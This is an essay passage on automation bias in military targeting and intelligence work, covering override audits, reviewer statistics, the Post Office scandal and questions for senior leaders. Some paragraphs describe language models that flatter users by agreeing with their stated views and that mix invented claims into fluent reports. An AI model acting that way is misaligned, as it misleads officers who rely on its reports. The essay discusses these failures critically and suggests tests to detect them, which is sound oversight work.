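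Adding even a fully independent reviewer can cause more good recommendations to be rejected. Suppose a second officer with the same skill as the one in the audit reviews the same 200 recommendations, and either officer can reject one. Wrong acceptances fall from 20 to 10, because each officer catches half the bad recommendations, but wrong rejections rise from 30 to about 54. That is worthwhile for strikes but not for warnings that only lead to doubling the guard. If the staff instead look for more evidence when the officers disagree, they can recover some of the good recommendations. These figures assume that the officers' mistakes are unrelated, but both officers will often misread the same blurred picture.

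The best evidence for protecting people who refuse is indirect. *Check the box!* also reports that flight-simulator participants showed less automation bias when researchers held them responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An officer held responsible for speed has a different incentive. Kahn and colleagues describe how the British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, over the people who disputed it. Managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the system was wrong, and 736 were wrongfully prosecuted.

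Protecting every refusal would also protect bad ones, such as an officer's refusal to use any software he didn't grow up with. A unit shouldn't penalise anyone for putting one target on hold, but it can audit overrides to find officers who reject good recommendations so often that they need training. CSET has proposed a responsible AI officer in each unit, who would document both system flaws and user mistakes. This would at least give those who object someone to take their evidence to.

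### Why are language models harder to calibrate against?

A yellow box on a picture is right or wrong, so an analyst can count the errors. A language model's page on enemy intentions may contain 30 claims, some true, some invented and some too vague to score, and all of them read equally well. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it covers tested this directly. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research showing that conversation with an AI can help people rely on it more appropriately than fixed explanations do, and other research in which conversation led people to follow the AI when it was wrong.

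The other difficulty is that, according to evidence cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, people trust and accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants choosing AI advisers for new tasks similarly shifted towards those that had earlier recommended the decision matching their own values, even over advisers that had given reasons matching those values for a different decision. An officer who can choose between models may therefore settle on the one that agrees with him.

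A simple calculation shows how little such agreement should raise an officer's confidence. Suppose he thinks an attack will come from the north, and his judgements of this kind are right 60 percent of the time. A language model agrees with him 90 percent of the time when he is right and 80 percent of the time when he is wrong, so its agreement should raise his confidence only to 63 percent. A colleague who agrees just as often when he is right, but only 30 percent of the time when he is wrong, should raise it to 82 percent, though the officer will probably find both equally reassuring.

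A leader can reduce a model's tendency to agree with him by not telling it what he thinks. He can also ask it, in separate conversations, for the best case that an attack will come from the north and the best case that it won't, then check the reports behind each. If both cases read equally well, he can't use the quality of the writing to judge which is right. His unit can measure the tendency by asking the model the same question with opposite opinions attached and counting how often the answer changes.

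People can also get too little from a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently failed to use much of what it could offer. But someone had already selected the relevant facts for those cases, and no enemy had planted false ones, so the model's lead would probably be smaller in an intelligence cell.

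In *Trust but Verify*, US Air Force officer Michael Perry (2026) advises commanders to treat language models as junior lieutenants, "flawed, capable, and in need of constant evaluation". He would judge them on character (whether a model fits military values), competence (whether it stays accurate under pressure) and control (whether people can override and audit it). He also suggests using them as devil's advocates where rank discourages dissent.

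Comparing a model to a lieutenant is a useful reminder to check its work, but the two differ in important ways. A model can write a clear and detailed brief without any reports, whereas a lieutenant who writes one has probably read them. A lieutenant's strengths also stay roughly the same from month to month, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Perry ranks models by weighted benchmark scores and acknowledges that these lack good measures of transparency and accountability. His paper came out in March 2026 but dates from May 2025, so the rankings are out of date, though the method may not be.

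### What can a senior leader ask?

A general may never see the image, the score or the analyst, only a line such as "launcher confirmed, high confidence". She can ask how often "high confidence" reports have been right in this area over the past two months, and out of how many cases. If nobody knows, the phrase expresses only an impression, and she should treat it as she would the opinion of a new officer whose record she hasn't seen.

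A leader can ask who last looked at the site, when they looked, and what else the building or vehicle might be. If an assessment is marked "confirmed", she can ask how many independent sources support it, not counting a language model's summary of them. She can also ask what the analyst wrote down before seeing the machine's answer and whether anyone disagreed. Unanimous agreement is reassuring only if people had recorded their views separately.

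The general should ask for the override audit, with the catch rate for planted errors and the number of good recommendations the staff rejected. Asking the staff whether they trust the system or find it useful is much less informative. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the people who made the most errors by following the AI also tended to rate it as more helpful. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, yet relied on it just as much. If the staff have rejected nothing for a month, planted errors would show whether the system is excellent or nobody is checking it.

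She can also check some cases herself each week by having an aide pick approved nominations at random, then tracing each one back to the original picture and reports. If 5 percent of approved nominations have a serious flaw, a sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one flawed case, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. The aide should choose the cases, because a staff that picks its own examples will naturally pick good ones.
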